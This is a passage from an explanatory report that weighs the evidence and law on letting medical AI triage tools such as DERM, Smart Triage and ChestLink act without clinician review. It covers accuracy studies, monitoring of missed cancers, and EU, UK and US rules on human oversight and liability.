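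The argument for acting without a clinician's review has four premises: the tool is at least as accurate as the clinicians it replaces, review adds delay, errors are recoverable, and monitoring will find them. Strong support for one premise can sometimes make up for weak support for another. For example, a defibrillator's shock is irreversible, but it must be given immediately.

Accuracy studies usually compare a tool with a clinician working alone, but a service deciding whether to drop review needs to compare the tool alone with the tool plus a reviewer. A tool can be as accurate as the average dermatologist and still make mistakes that a dermatologist would have caught, because the two don't always miss the same cases.

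### Which lesions DERM discharges

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by Skin Analytics, is a machine-learning tool that checks photographs for skin cancer. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, describes how DERM fits into the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). A GP first refers an adult to the pathway. A trained member of staff then photographs the lesion with a smartphone through a magnifying lens, and DERM labels the image.

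If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on what to watch for. The benign labels cover ordinary moles, age spots, seborrhoeic keratoses (warty growths common in older people), dermatofibromas (small firm lumps) and harmless growths of blood vessels. If DERM labels the lesion as a possible melanoma, either of the two other main skin cancers, or one of two pre-cancerous conditions, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious label. NICE lists atypical moles separately from the benign labels but seems to count them as benign elsewhere in its guidance.

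About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, including those on the palms, soles and nails and those hidden by hair. Patients with these lesions need a dermatologist's assessment from the start.

### How accurate it is

NICE relied on an independent assessment that Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues later published in full as *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2026). They searched the literature in November 2023, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests. They pooled data that the company supplied and found that DERM caught 96.1 per cent of cancers, with a specificity of 65.4 per cent.

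Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same patients. In one, DERM caught 94.0 per cent of cancers and dermatologists who viewed images remotely caught 97.0 per cent. Those percentages match 63 and 65 of 67 cancers, a difference of two lesions. In the other, DERM caught 96.0 per cent and dermatologists who saw the patients in person caught 93.8 per cent. But the dermatologists correctly cleared 77.4 per cent of the lesions that weren't cancer, while DERM cleared only 45.0 per cent.

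NICE's committee concluded that no evidence showed DERM to be less sensitive than dermatologists, which is weaker than finding the two equally sensitive. Neither study tested for equivalence, and with only 67 cancers, a difference of several percentage points in dermatologists' favour could go undetected. The comparison with face-to-face care also used a single dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference for every lesion that wasn't biopsied.

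DERM's specificity is even less certain. Estimates range from 42 per cent, in the company's own economic model, to 73 per cent in NHS use. The tool might therefore clear anywhere from about four to seven in ten harmless lesions, which greatly affects how much work it saves.

Walton and colleagues also found that every study had excluded many patients (15.6 to 27.4 per cent where the study reported it), including some with hair or tattoos over the lesion, which would have been harder for DERM to assess. This matters more if a clinic doesn't apply the same exclusions strictly, for example because a hurried photographer lets unsuitable lesions through. Accuracy also varied with the model of phone, and the main studies used older versions of DERM with different cut-offs from the version then in use.

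### What a second read adds

DERM's makers intend it for use either alone or with a second read of the lesions it labels benign. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95 per cent of cancers, a second read would raise this to about 98 per cent. But at two NHS trusts, the second readers overturned 40 to 50 per cent of DERM's discharges.

We can combine these figures with two others from NICE. About 6 per cent of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, and DERM might clear about half of the lesions it assesses. The result is a rough estimate because the figures come from different groups of patients.

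| For 1,000 eligible lesions, 60 of them cancers | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions that go on to an NHS dermatologist | 500 | 700 to 750 |
| Cancers missed | 3 | About 1 |

So the second reader finds roughly two more cancers but overturns 200 to 250 discharges, or well over a hundred for each extra cancer. By the simple formula for whether review raises accuracy, this reviewer would make DERM much worse, but a missed cancer matters far more than an unnecessary dermatologist review.

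The cost is easier to judge in money. The company charges £17 for a second read, and an NHS dermatologist's remote review costs £8.20. At those prices, each extra cancer found costs a little under £6,000, before any biopsies. That seems cheap for a melanoma. It is less obviously worthwhile for a basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely spreads, and most of the cancers that DERM would discharge are of this kind. (Walton and colleagues put patients discharged with a cancer at around 1 per cent, more than in the table, probably because cancer was commoner among the trial patients.)

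DERM may well be as accurate as a dermatologist, then, and a second read would still catch cancers that it misses.

### Whose time the review takes

Holding a discharge letter for a day or two harms almost nobody, so the delay to the patient under review is a poor reason to drop the second read.

The better reason for letting DERM discharge patients without a clinician's review is that other patients are waiting. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, its response to the guidance, reports that over 650,000 people joined the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and that 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. People with painful conditions such as severe psoriasis also wait, because urgent referrals take up dermatologists' time. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30 per cent of cases. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection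 system gets green light for conditional NHS use* says DERM could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway. That halving applies only to eligible lesions, which are three quarters of the total, so it amounts to about 38 per cent of all cases, closer to NHS England's figure.

The freed time may not be a real saving. DERM recognises only a few kinds of benign lesion, and a patient it discharges may have an inflamed or painful condition that still needs a diagnosis. A dermatologist would often have provided one at the first appointment. With DERM, the patient may instead join the routine list and need an appointment a few months later. Walton and colleagues warn that DERM may slow progress to a diagnosis, and NICE has asked for evidence that covers urgent and routine clinics together.

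### Finding the cancers it misses

Patients can recover from a wrong discharge if someone notices it in time. With DERM, that someone is usually the patient, who has just received a reassuring letter. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that people wouldn't trust a discharge by AI alone and would go back to their GP. Most of these visits would waste appointments, but the few patients with a missed cancer would be right to go back.

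Monitoring has the same limitation. The company's NHS data covered 85,955 lesions, but the sensitivity figures could include only the 27,747 that had been assessed in hospital with a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome. The price list includes a discount of £2.30 per referral for hospitals that share biopsy results. This is a sensible incentive, but surgeons mostly biopsy the lesions that DERM has sent on, so the results will show how often DERM raises a false alarm and very little about the cancers it has discharged.

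Finding missed cases among discharged patients requires following those patients, for example by checking their names against later pathology records. A second read of each discharged lesion finds some of them immediately. A service that stops the second read therefore loses both a safeguard and its quickest source of information about misses. This is probably the biggest difficulty for the argument for autonomy, because the evidence that would justify removing review becomes harder to collect once review has gone.

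If a new version of DERM tends to misjudge pale melanomas, every clinic using it wrongly discharges patients who have them, whereas a dermatologist with the same tendency harms patients at only one clinic. The company could correct the fault everywhere at once, but only after somebody had connected cases that might number just one or two at each hospital.

### From more research to conditional use

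NICE's committee first proposed more research, according to NHS England. The final guidance of May 2025 allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company and hospitals gather evidence. NHS England describes the change as a "use and learn" approach adopted after detailed review. In response to a formal challenge to the process, a panel considered whether the committee had properly weighed users' experience, the likely benefits and risks, and the steps that could make DERM safe in the meantime.

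The permission has conditions. The company must confirm every year that the evidence is being gathered, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy and add safeguards where necessary, which may include a clinician's review. A clinician must review the cases of patients with black or brown skin.

This last rule exists because the evidence is thin. One of the two comparative studies included no patients with black skin, and in the other they made up 1 per cent. The company's more recent data include no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but there were few such patients and only a handful of cancers among them, so DERM had little opportunity to miss one. Skin Analytics argues that doctors are also less accurate on darker skin, and that these patients more often end up on routine lists, where they may wait up to a year. If that's right, the second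 read protects these patients less than others, though it is unlikely to leave them worse off than DERM alone unless it delays their care.

The rule also depends on somebody recording skin colour. In the study at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk, 44 per cent of patients had no recorded skin type. A clinic with similar records could follow the guidance and still discharge, without a review, many of the people the guidance is meant to protect.

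### What "local confidence" should mean

NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". The advice gives no numerical threshold or test for that confidence, so a hospital under pressure could declare itself confident after a month without problems.

The phrase "implementation practices" is apt, however, because a single hospital can't learn much about DERM's accuracy. It would expect about three missed cancers among 500 discharged lesions, and even six wouldn't be enough to prove that anything was wrong. Being confident in DERM's accuracy requires combining results from many hospitals, perhaps through the independent data oversight group that NHS England plans to set up.

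A hospital can check its own part of the work by counting how many photographs were too poor to use, how many ineligible lesions still reached DERM, and how many patients have a recorded skin type. It can also track every case in which a second reader overturned a discharge until there is a final diagnosis. If 200 overturned discharges include no cancers, the readers are probably too cautious. If they include five, DERM is performing worse than its published accuracy, and the hospital should keep the second read and report the cases.

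The hospital should also rehearse rechecking past cases. If Skin Analytics announced that a software update had been misreading one kind of lesion for three weeks, the hospital should be able to list the affected patients and have a dermatologist look at their images within days. If finding them would take a month, the hospital has no good reason for confidence, however good its figures have been. Because changes can introduce errors, the second read should return whenever the version of DERM, the phone or the photography team changes, until the hospital has checked that its results still hold.

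Before the first patient is triaged, I would write down the decision to stop and the counts that would justify or reverse it.

### Smart Triage and the missing safety figure

Smart Triage, a general-practice tool, acts without review on a far wider range of complaints than DERM. It grades each request as emergency, same day, next day, within five days, or routine, and lets patients book appointments based on that grade. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Smart Triage* calls it the UK's only fully autonomous system for triage and booking in GP practices.

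Most accounts describe Rapid Health's system as AI. *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (Suwar, 2024), a set of slides by a trainee GP, describes it as rule-based with no machine learning. Rapid Health's own *Service Definition* (2026) mentions "AI-enabled components" but describes them only as supporting automation and scale. If the grading is still rule-based, it is at least easy to audit.

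The best-known results come from one practice, the Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, where the consultancy Unity Insights evaluated the tool between October 2023 and February 2024 with NHS funding. *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* (Health Tech World, 2024) reports that the system allocated 91 per cent of appointments without staff or clinicians, and that waits for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to 3. Both that article and *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) report that the share of patients booked for the same day fell from 62 to 19 per cent.

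Both accounts list acceptability, implementation, effectiveness and the effect on health inequalities as what the evaluation assessed, but not safety. Neither gives an under-triage rate, a comparison with clinicians' grades, or a count of patients who went to an emergency department after the software had booked them a later appointment. iatroX's *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS*, a blog by a company that sells a clinical reference tool, claims that the evaluation found no safety concerns and that the system correctly escalated urgent cases. It gives no figures or method, so readers can't tell whether the evaluators looked for safety problems. Suwar's slides give a 95.8 per cent rate of agreement with clinicians for Visiba, a rival tool that keeps clinicians in charge, but no rate for Smart Triage.

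Without the missing figure, we can't tell whether the fall in same-day bookings is good news. It is if most of those patients had asked for a same-day slot because it was the only way to see anyone, but not if the software moved people with urgent illnesses to a later day. The evaluation also compared one practice before and after a change that included longer appointments, so the software may not be the only reason waits got shorter.

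The tool can make grading errors more recoverable by shortening the wait for an appointment. When the appointment is the first review, waiting 3 days instead of 11 means a wrongly graded patient sees a clinician 8 days sooner. That would help many people with a slowly worsening infection, but not the hypothetical woman with the tight chest, whose case had to be reviewed by the next morning.

A correct grade can also lead to a wrong booking. Practices can't alter Rapid Health's clinical logic, but they can decide which appointments, services and pools of capacity each result leads to. A practice that linked the next-day grade to a clinic with no free slots until Friday would delay patients even if the software made no errors. An audit of the grades alone would miss this, so the practice also has to check when patients were seen.

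Shaw and colleagues note that research on AI triage in primary care often discusses hypothesised benefits more than demonstrated ones. Their own evaluation should finish by the end of January 2027. Until someone publishes outcomes for patients whom Smart Triage booked without review, the argument for it is that it improves access. Better access is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a practice can safely let the software handle chest pain without a clinician's review.

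### Eye screening and chest X-rays

Autonomous eye screening is better supported, mainly because the task is much narrower. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina and gives a result without an eye specialist. Patients with a positive result or unreadable photographs go to a specialist, and those with a negative result are tested again in a year. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the program detected 87 per cent of patients with more than mild damage and correctly gave a negative result to 91 per cent of those without it.

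Yearly testing reduces the risk of using the tool without a clinician's review, even though it misses one case in eight. The damage usually develops over years, so the next test gives another chance to detect it before most patients lose any sight. This doesn't protect patients who don't return, and a program that has missed an unusual pattern once may miss it again.

Immediate results can also help. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, everyone offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist. However, the second group had to make a separate trip, so the trial tested the convenience of an on-the-spot examination, which a clinic might also provide with photographs and a remote human reader.

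A program called ChestLink issues reports on chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European approval in 2022. A Danish team led by Plesner tested it in 2023 on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients. ChestLink identified 99.1 per cent of the abnormal X-rays. Hospital radiologists had originally reported 72 per cent of them as abnormal, but radiologists often leave out findings they consider trivial.

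It achieved this by being extremely cautious. It could have reported only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8 per cent of all the images. It would also have classified 10 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one with a critical finding. About 1 in 13 of the images that no radiologist would have read was therefore abnormal. A hospital has to decide whether having radiologists read about 8 per cent fewer images justifies missing these abnormalities. That depends a good deal on what the abnormalities were and whether the patients' doctors would have looked at the images anyway.

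The X-ray study was retrospective, as was the 2026 evaluation of a language-model agent that triages readings patients send from home. Such studies can compare a tool's grades with clinicians' grades. But the agent's grades did not affect anyone's care, so its evaluation can't show whether patients would have answered the agent's messages or how long a wrong grade would have gone unnoticed.

### Fewer readers in breast screening

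Supporters of autonomy sometimes cite MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent less reading and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without AI. The extra cancers could be harmless ones, so the number that appeared between screening rounds matters more. Results published in early 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

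MASAI is excellent evidence for using a score to decide how much review a case gets. It doesn't test what happens with no review, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. When the program gave a low score to a woman who had cancer, the radiologist could still find it, and the trial would count that as a success for the AI group. Without the radiologist, the cancer would have been missed. Removing the only reader is also different in kind from removing one of two, because it leaves no one who might notice that the program has failed.

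The trial's data could help to estimate the harm of removing the last reader, which the trial did not test. A program working alone would have missed the cancers that a single radiologist found in low-scoring mammograms, so counting them gives a minimum for that harm.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot that withdraws review more explicitly. An AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Reports of the launch said doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acted alone.

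Renewing prescriptions suits automation better than most triage does, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and a patient whom the system refuses can ask a doctor. The main danger is that the system renews a prescription that should have been stopped, for example because the patient's kidney function has worsened or another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with it. Staff who notice the error can cancel the next supply, but the patient may already have taken some of the tablets.

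A fixed number is better than "local confidence" because everyone can see whether the company has reached it. But the plan also needs to specify how many errors in the 250 would mean that doctors keep reviewing renewals. Even if the 250 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be above one in a hundred. The doctors might also miss errors, for the same reasons that reviewers miss them elsewhere. And one class can contain both a drug that almost anyone can keep taking and a drug that needs regular blood tests. If 240 of the 250 renewals were for the first drug, the company would learn very little about the second.

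Doctronic's supporting evidence at launch included 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plans reportedly matched doctors' plans 99.2 per cent of the time. Urgent care is a different task, and matching a doctor's plan for a sore throat is weak evidence that the system would notice that a patient's last kidney test was two years ago.

### Objections from patients and clinicians

Walton and colleagues found that patients and clinicians generally accepted DERM as part of the pathway but strongly resisted its use without a dermatologist's assessment, with clinicians resisting most. NICE reported less resistance among 18 professionals interviewed at four NHS trusts. Most accepted DERM and could imagine eventually dropping the review if the evidence supported it. The two findings are compatible if people object to removing the review now but not to removing it eventually. Staff who already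 work with a tool may also be more inclined to like it, which could explain some of the difference.

The 21 patients in the same evaluation were very satisfied, largely because of the speed. For some, knowing that a professional would check the result was important to accepting AI at all. Their satisfaction therefore doesn't show that patients would accept autonomous use, which would remove that check.

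Some of the objections are about what a photograph leaves out. A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the rest of the skin and may find a melanoma that nobody had asked about. NICE's experts reply that clinics are too short of staff to examine everyone's whole body, so DERM isn't removing something most patients now get. This is a fair description of current practice, but a weaker reason to design a service that could never offer a whole-body examination.

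Other people object because they think a person should make a decision about cancer, even if a machine is equally accurate, so accuracy figures can't answer them. The best reply is that clinicians who spend less time confirming harmless moles could spend more on patients with melanoma or severe psoriasis. I find this persuasive where those patients do get the extra time, but NICE says nobody has yet shown that this happens with DERM.

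Patient consent is a partial solution. NHS England recommends that hospitals obtain informed consent before DERM analyses an image, and patients can decline. NICE's experts add that people need to know how accurate the tool is and how long they would wait with and without it. Patients have a real choice only if the wait for a dermatologist is tolerable. Someone told that AI can answer this week and a doctor in two months will probably choose the AI, but the clinic shouldn't record that as a preference for being assessed without a human.

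## What the law requires of human review

No general rule in the EU, the UK or the US requires a clinician to review every triage result before the pathway acts. European and British data protection law come closest. In Europe, consent is one of the few grounds on which a program may take an important decision using health data without human involvement. American federal law mostly regulates the software, while a few states regulate particular decisions.

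Where a patient lives determines whether a machine-learning program can lawfully triage her request without anyone reading it before her appointment. For example, a woman might report a changing mole on her practice's online form. The program grades the request as routine and books an appointment in two weeks, and nobody reads the form before then.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the duty. A supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse any output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the hospital or practice to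 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires a clinician to see a case before the pathway acts. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. For triage, oversight only has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so review after action can be enough. A regulator could still reasonably object if review always comes after the review deadline, because reversing the output would then be too late to help the patient.

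Rule-based tools may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system by its ability to infer. The recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A fixed questionnaire could therefore put the woman in the same two-week slot without any duty applying under Article 14.

### Which triage tools are high-risk

An AI tool can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a medical device or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that the device route depends on whether an outside body has to assess the product. EU device law generally requires outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, but not for class I devices, which most makers certify themselves.

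Annex III of the EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give as an example a program that ranks patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. An emergency triage tool that is a medical device but doesn't meet the conditions for being high-risk as a device is still high-risk under Annex III, so a maker gains little by certifying it in class I.

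The European Commission reasons that adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Software that flags a life-threatening call in a queue is high-risk even if the operator decides which call to answer first. Suppliers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

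The Act exempts some listed tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not tools that profile people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health, so a program that scores symptoms would probably not be exempt.

The woman's appointment is harder to classify. The European Commission places software that schedules medical appointments outside the emergency category because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies. But the program in her case also decided how long she could wait. Another Annex III category covers access to public services, including healthcare, and the Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a tool that ranks people for limited home-care hours. If that tool is high-risk, one that ranks patients for a public clinic's appointments arguably is too. The draft guidelines don't discuss such a program.

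These guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog, the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

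### Later start dates, and perhaps different duties

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to any triage tool. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

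A supplier that lawfully put a product model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 that wasn't designed to meet Article 14. Suppliers and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a tool on data from new patients counts as a significant change.

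The duties for devices may also change before they apply. In March 2026, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that a proposed amendment would leave medical AI labelled high-risk but with no meaningful obligations. Lawmakers made that change for machinery but not for medical devices. For devices, they agreed on a narrower power to limit the Act's requirements where device law already imposes similar ones, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports.

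The argument has continued despite that compromise. The Commission has separately proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee's members also want health institutions to have rules on the human oversight of high-risk devices. If such rules specified when oversight must happen, they could matter more to patients than Article 14 does.

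### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to automated triage, whether it uses a simple questionnaire or a language model. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so patients don't have to invoke it.

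In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a German credit agency's argument that it merely supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The agency, SCHUFA, had given a bad score to a woman who was then refused a loan by a lender. A triage service might similarly argue that its software only produces a score and that people make the decisions.

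The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role. They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score worked.

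The first argument applies well to triage. If a hospital receives urgency scores from an outside company and its booking staff follow them in 99 of 100 cases, the company's score may count as the decision, even though staff make every booking. But the judgment rests on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A court would need similar evidence about the hospital's staff, and a high rate of agreement alone wouldn't show whether they had read the cases.

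SCHUFA's argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker when the practice runs the tool itself, because the practice is then responsible for both the score and the booking, and the patient knows whom to ask. The practice has made a decision with or without SCHUFA, and it needs to show that a person took part in it. European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that this person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

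If the program books the appointment on Monday and a doctor reads the form on Tuesday, no human took part in Monday's decision. The practice could argue that a provisional booking has no significant effect if a doctor confirms it the next morning. That argument is plausible for a patient with a mole but much less so for one with a tight chest.

Nobody reads the woman's form for two weeks, so her booking is solely automated. It is less certain that the booking affects her significantly. The regulators' guidelines list decisions about access to health services as an example of significant effects, and a two-week wait with a possible melanoma seems serious enough to qualify, though the same wait for a repeat blood pressure check probably isn't. The Court of Justice has not settled which medical waiting times count as significant.

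If the effect is significant, the practice needs either her explicit consent or a law that permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest and protects her rights, because the decision used health data. The usual legal ground for processing medical records, that a clinic needs them to provide care, is not enough. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is a much longer wait. Even if her consent is valid, she can give her own account, contest the result and demand that a person intervene.

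### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to take significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

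This relaxation largely doesn't apply to health data. A significant decision based even partly on such data can be solely automated in only two cases. The first is when the patient has given explicit consent. The second is when the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An NHS practice might argue that its statutory duty to provide care authorises automatic booking, but that argument is untested. The practice would still have to show why the public interest requires a program to act without a clinician.

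The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The phrase "in the taking of" makes it hard to count a review after the booking as meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count, so they could settle the question for triage.

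The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, set out its expectations for reviewers in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider all the available information, including factors the system didn't use. They also need the authority and competence to override the recommendation, and shouldn't apply it routinely. A GP who approves 60 bookings with one click would probably not meet these expectations, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that even a slower review can fail.

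The result for the woman in England is close to what it would be in the EU. If the two-week wait is significant, her practice needs her explicit consent or a suitable legal basis to let the program fix the appointment on its own. Without either, a person with real influence over the decision has to consider her request first. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

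Medical device law doesn't supply the missing rule on human review. It may well cover software that interprets symptoms to set a patient's urgency, though not software that only books appointments. British device law still follows an older European system that lets makers put much of this software in class I and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates devices, has planned for years to move many such products into higher classes. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. A higher class would bring outside scrutiny of the evidence, but wouldn't by itself require a clinician to read each case.

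### Independent review in the United States

American federal law gives patients no general right to have a person take part in a medical decision. Human review does affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions.

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
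- It supports a health professional's decisions by offering recommendations.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on it.

The last condition requires that the software allow a doctor to review the basis of its recommendations, so exempt software doesn't become a device if the doctor never does. In its guidance on decision support, last revised in January 2026, the FDA is particularly cautious about time-critical uses, because a professional is unlikely to have time for that review in an emergency. A sepsis alarm that requires action within minutes would therefore usually remain a device. The FDA examines products that fall outside the exemption, but it can still authorise them to act without a clinician's review, as it did with the eye-screening program IDx-DR.

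The FDA has a much more specific rule for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list. Such software is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The regulation describes a program that alerts clinicians to a scan while the normal reading process continues for every patient, and that never removes a case from the reading queue. A radiologist will therefore eventually read any scan the program misses, but not necessarily in time. The rule also doesn't prevent the added delay for unflagged patients in the one-reader queue.

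The woman's program can't use the decision-support exemption, since it acts on her request without making a recommendation to a professional. Congress also exempted administrative software, including appointment schedules, but judging the urgency of a symptom is more than scheduling. The FDA might still choose not to enforce its device rules against the program. It says in its policy on device software that it doesn't intend to enforce them against questionnaires that use a patient's symptoms to suggest which type of health care facility they need. A program that also sets the appointment date does more than that, and the policy doesn't clearly cover it. If she had uploaded a photograph and the program had analysed the mole, the case for regulation would be much stronger.

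State laws protect patients more directly, but mostly when an insurer refuses to pay. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary before a health plan can deny, delay or change it for lack of medical necessity. From July 2026, Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. That comes closer to prohibiting bulk signatures like those Cigna's doctors allegedly gave. Neither law covers a clinic that offers a patient a late appointment.

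Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates. Illinois bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan it drafts. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them, but exempts administrative messages such as appointment bookings. A message telling the woman that her mole could wait might need the disclaimer, while one giving only the date and time of her appointment would not.

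California's privacy regulator has written perhaps the clearest American definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 2027, but the state's privacy law exempts most medical records that health privacy law already covers, so the definition will rarely help patients in a clinic.

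In most states, the woman's clinic could probably let the program book her appointment before anyone read her form. The main legal restraint would be the risk of a malpractice claim.

### Who is liable when the clinician only signed

Suppose a GP did approve the woman's booking, along with 59 others, without opening any of them. The mole was a melanoma, and it spread before she saw a doctor. She could bring a claim against the GP, the practice or the company that made the program.

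In England, a court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the GP did and whether that practice withstands logical scrutiny. A GP who approved a clinical decision without reading the case would find this hard to defend. The GP's signature might even make their position worse, because it shows that they had accepted responsibility for the case.

But the woman also has to prove that a proper review would have changed her outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42 to 25 per cent. He lost in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, because he would probably not have survived even with prompt treatment. The judges refused to compensate him for the lost chance alone. Many US states allow some form of claim for a lost chance, so the same delay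 could lead to a different result there.

This limits how well liability protects waiting patients. Hanna and colleagues' estimate for cancer surgery implied about one more death per 100 patients for each four weeks of delay. A practice that delays hundreds of patients by two weeks may therefore cause harm that almost none of them could prove in an English court.

If the GP's queue was so long that even a careful review would have come too late, the patient has a better claim against the organisation that designed the process than against the GP. In the English case *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, and a bleed left him permanently disabled. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had breached its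 duty by giving him misleading information, even though the receptionist had no clinical training. A court could apply similar reasoning to an automatic message that wrongly tells a patient she can safely wait, but none appears to have done so yet.

The company is easier to sue in the EU than in Britain. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can presume a defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Another person's carelessness doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the patient, so the GP's signature wouldn't protect the company if its program was defective. Britain's main product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under it. American states differ on whether such software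 is a product.

Companies often state in their instructions that a clinician must review every result. If the practice replaced that review with one click for 60 patients, the company would probably argue that the practice had misused the product. The woman's lawyers could reply that automation bias is well known and that the company should have expected hurried approvals. Article 14 would support that argument once it applies, because it requires oversight to address reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. No court in the EU, the UK or the US appears to have decided how to divide responsibility among a clinician who approved a triage grade without reading it, the employer who left no time to read it, and the company whose program assigned the wrong grade.

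## Showing that a pathway is safe before and after launch

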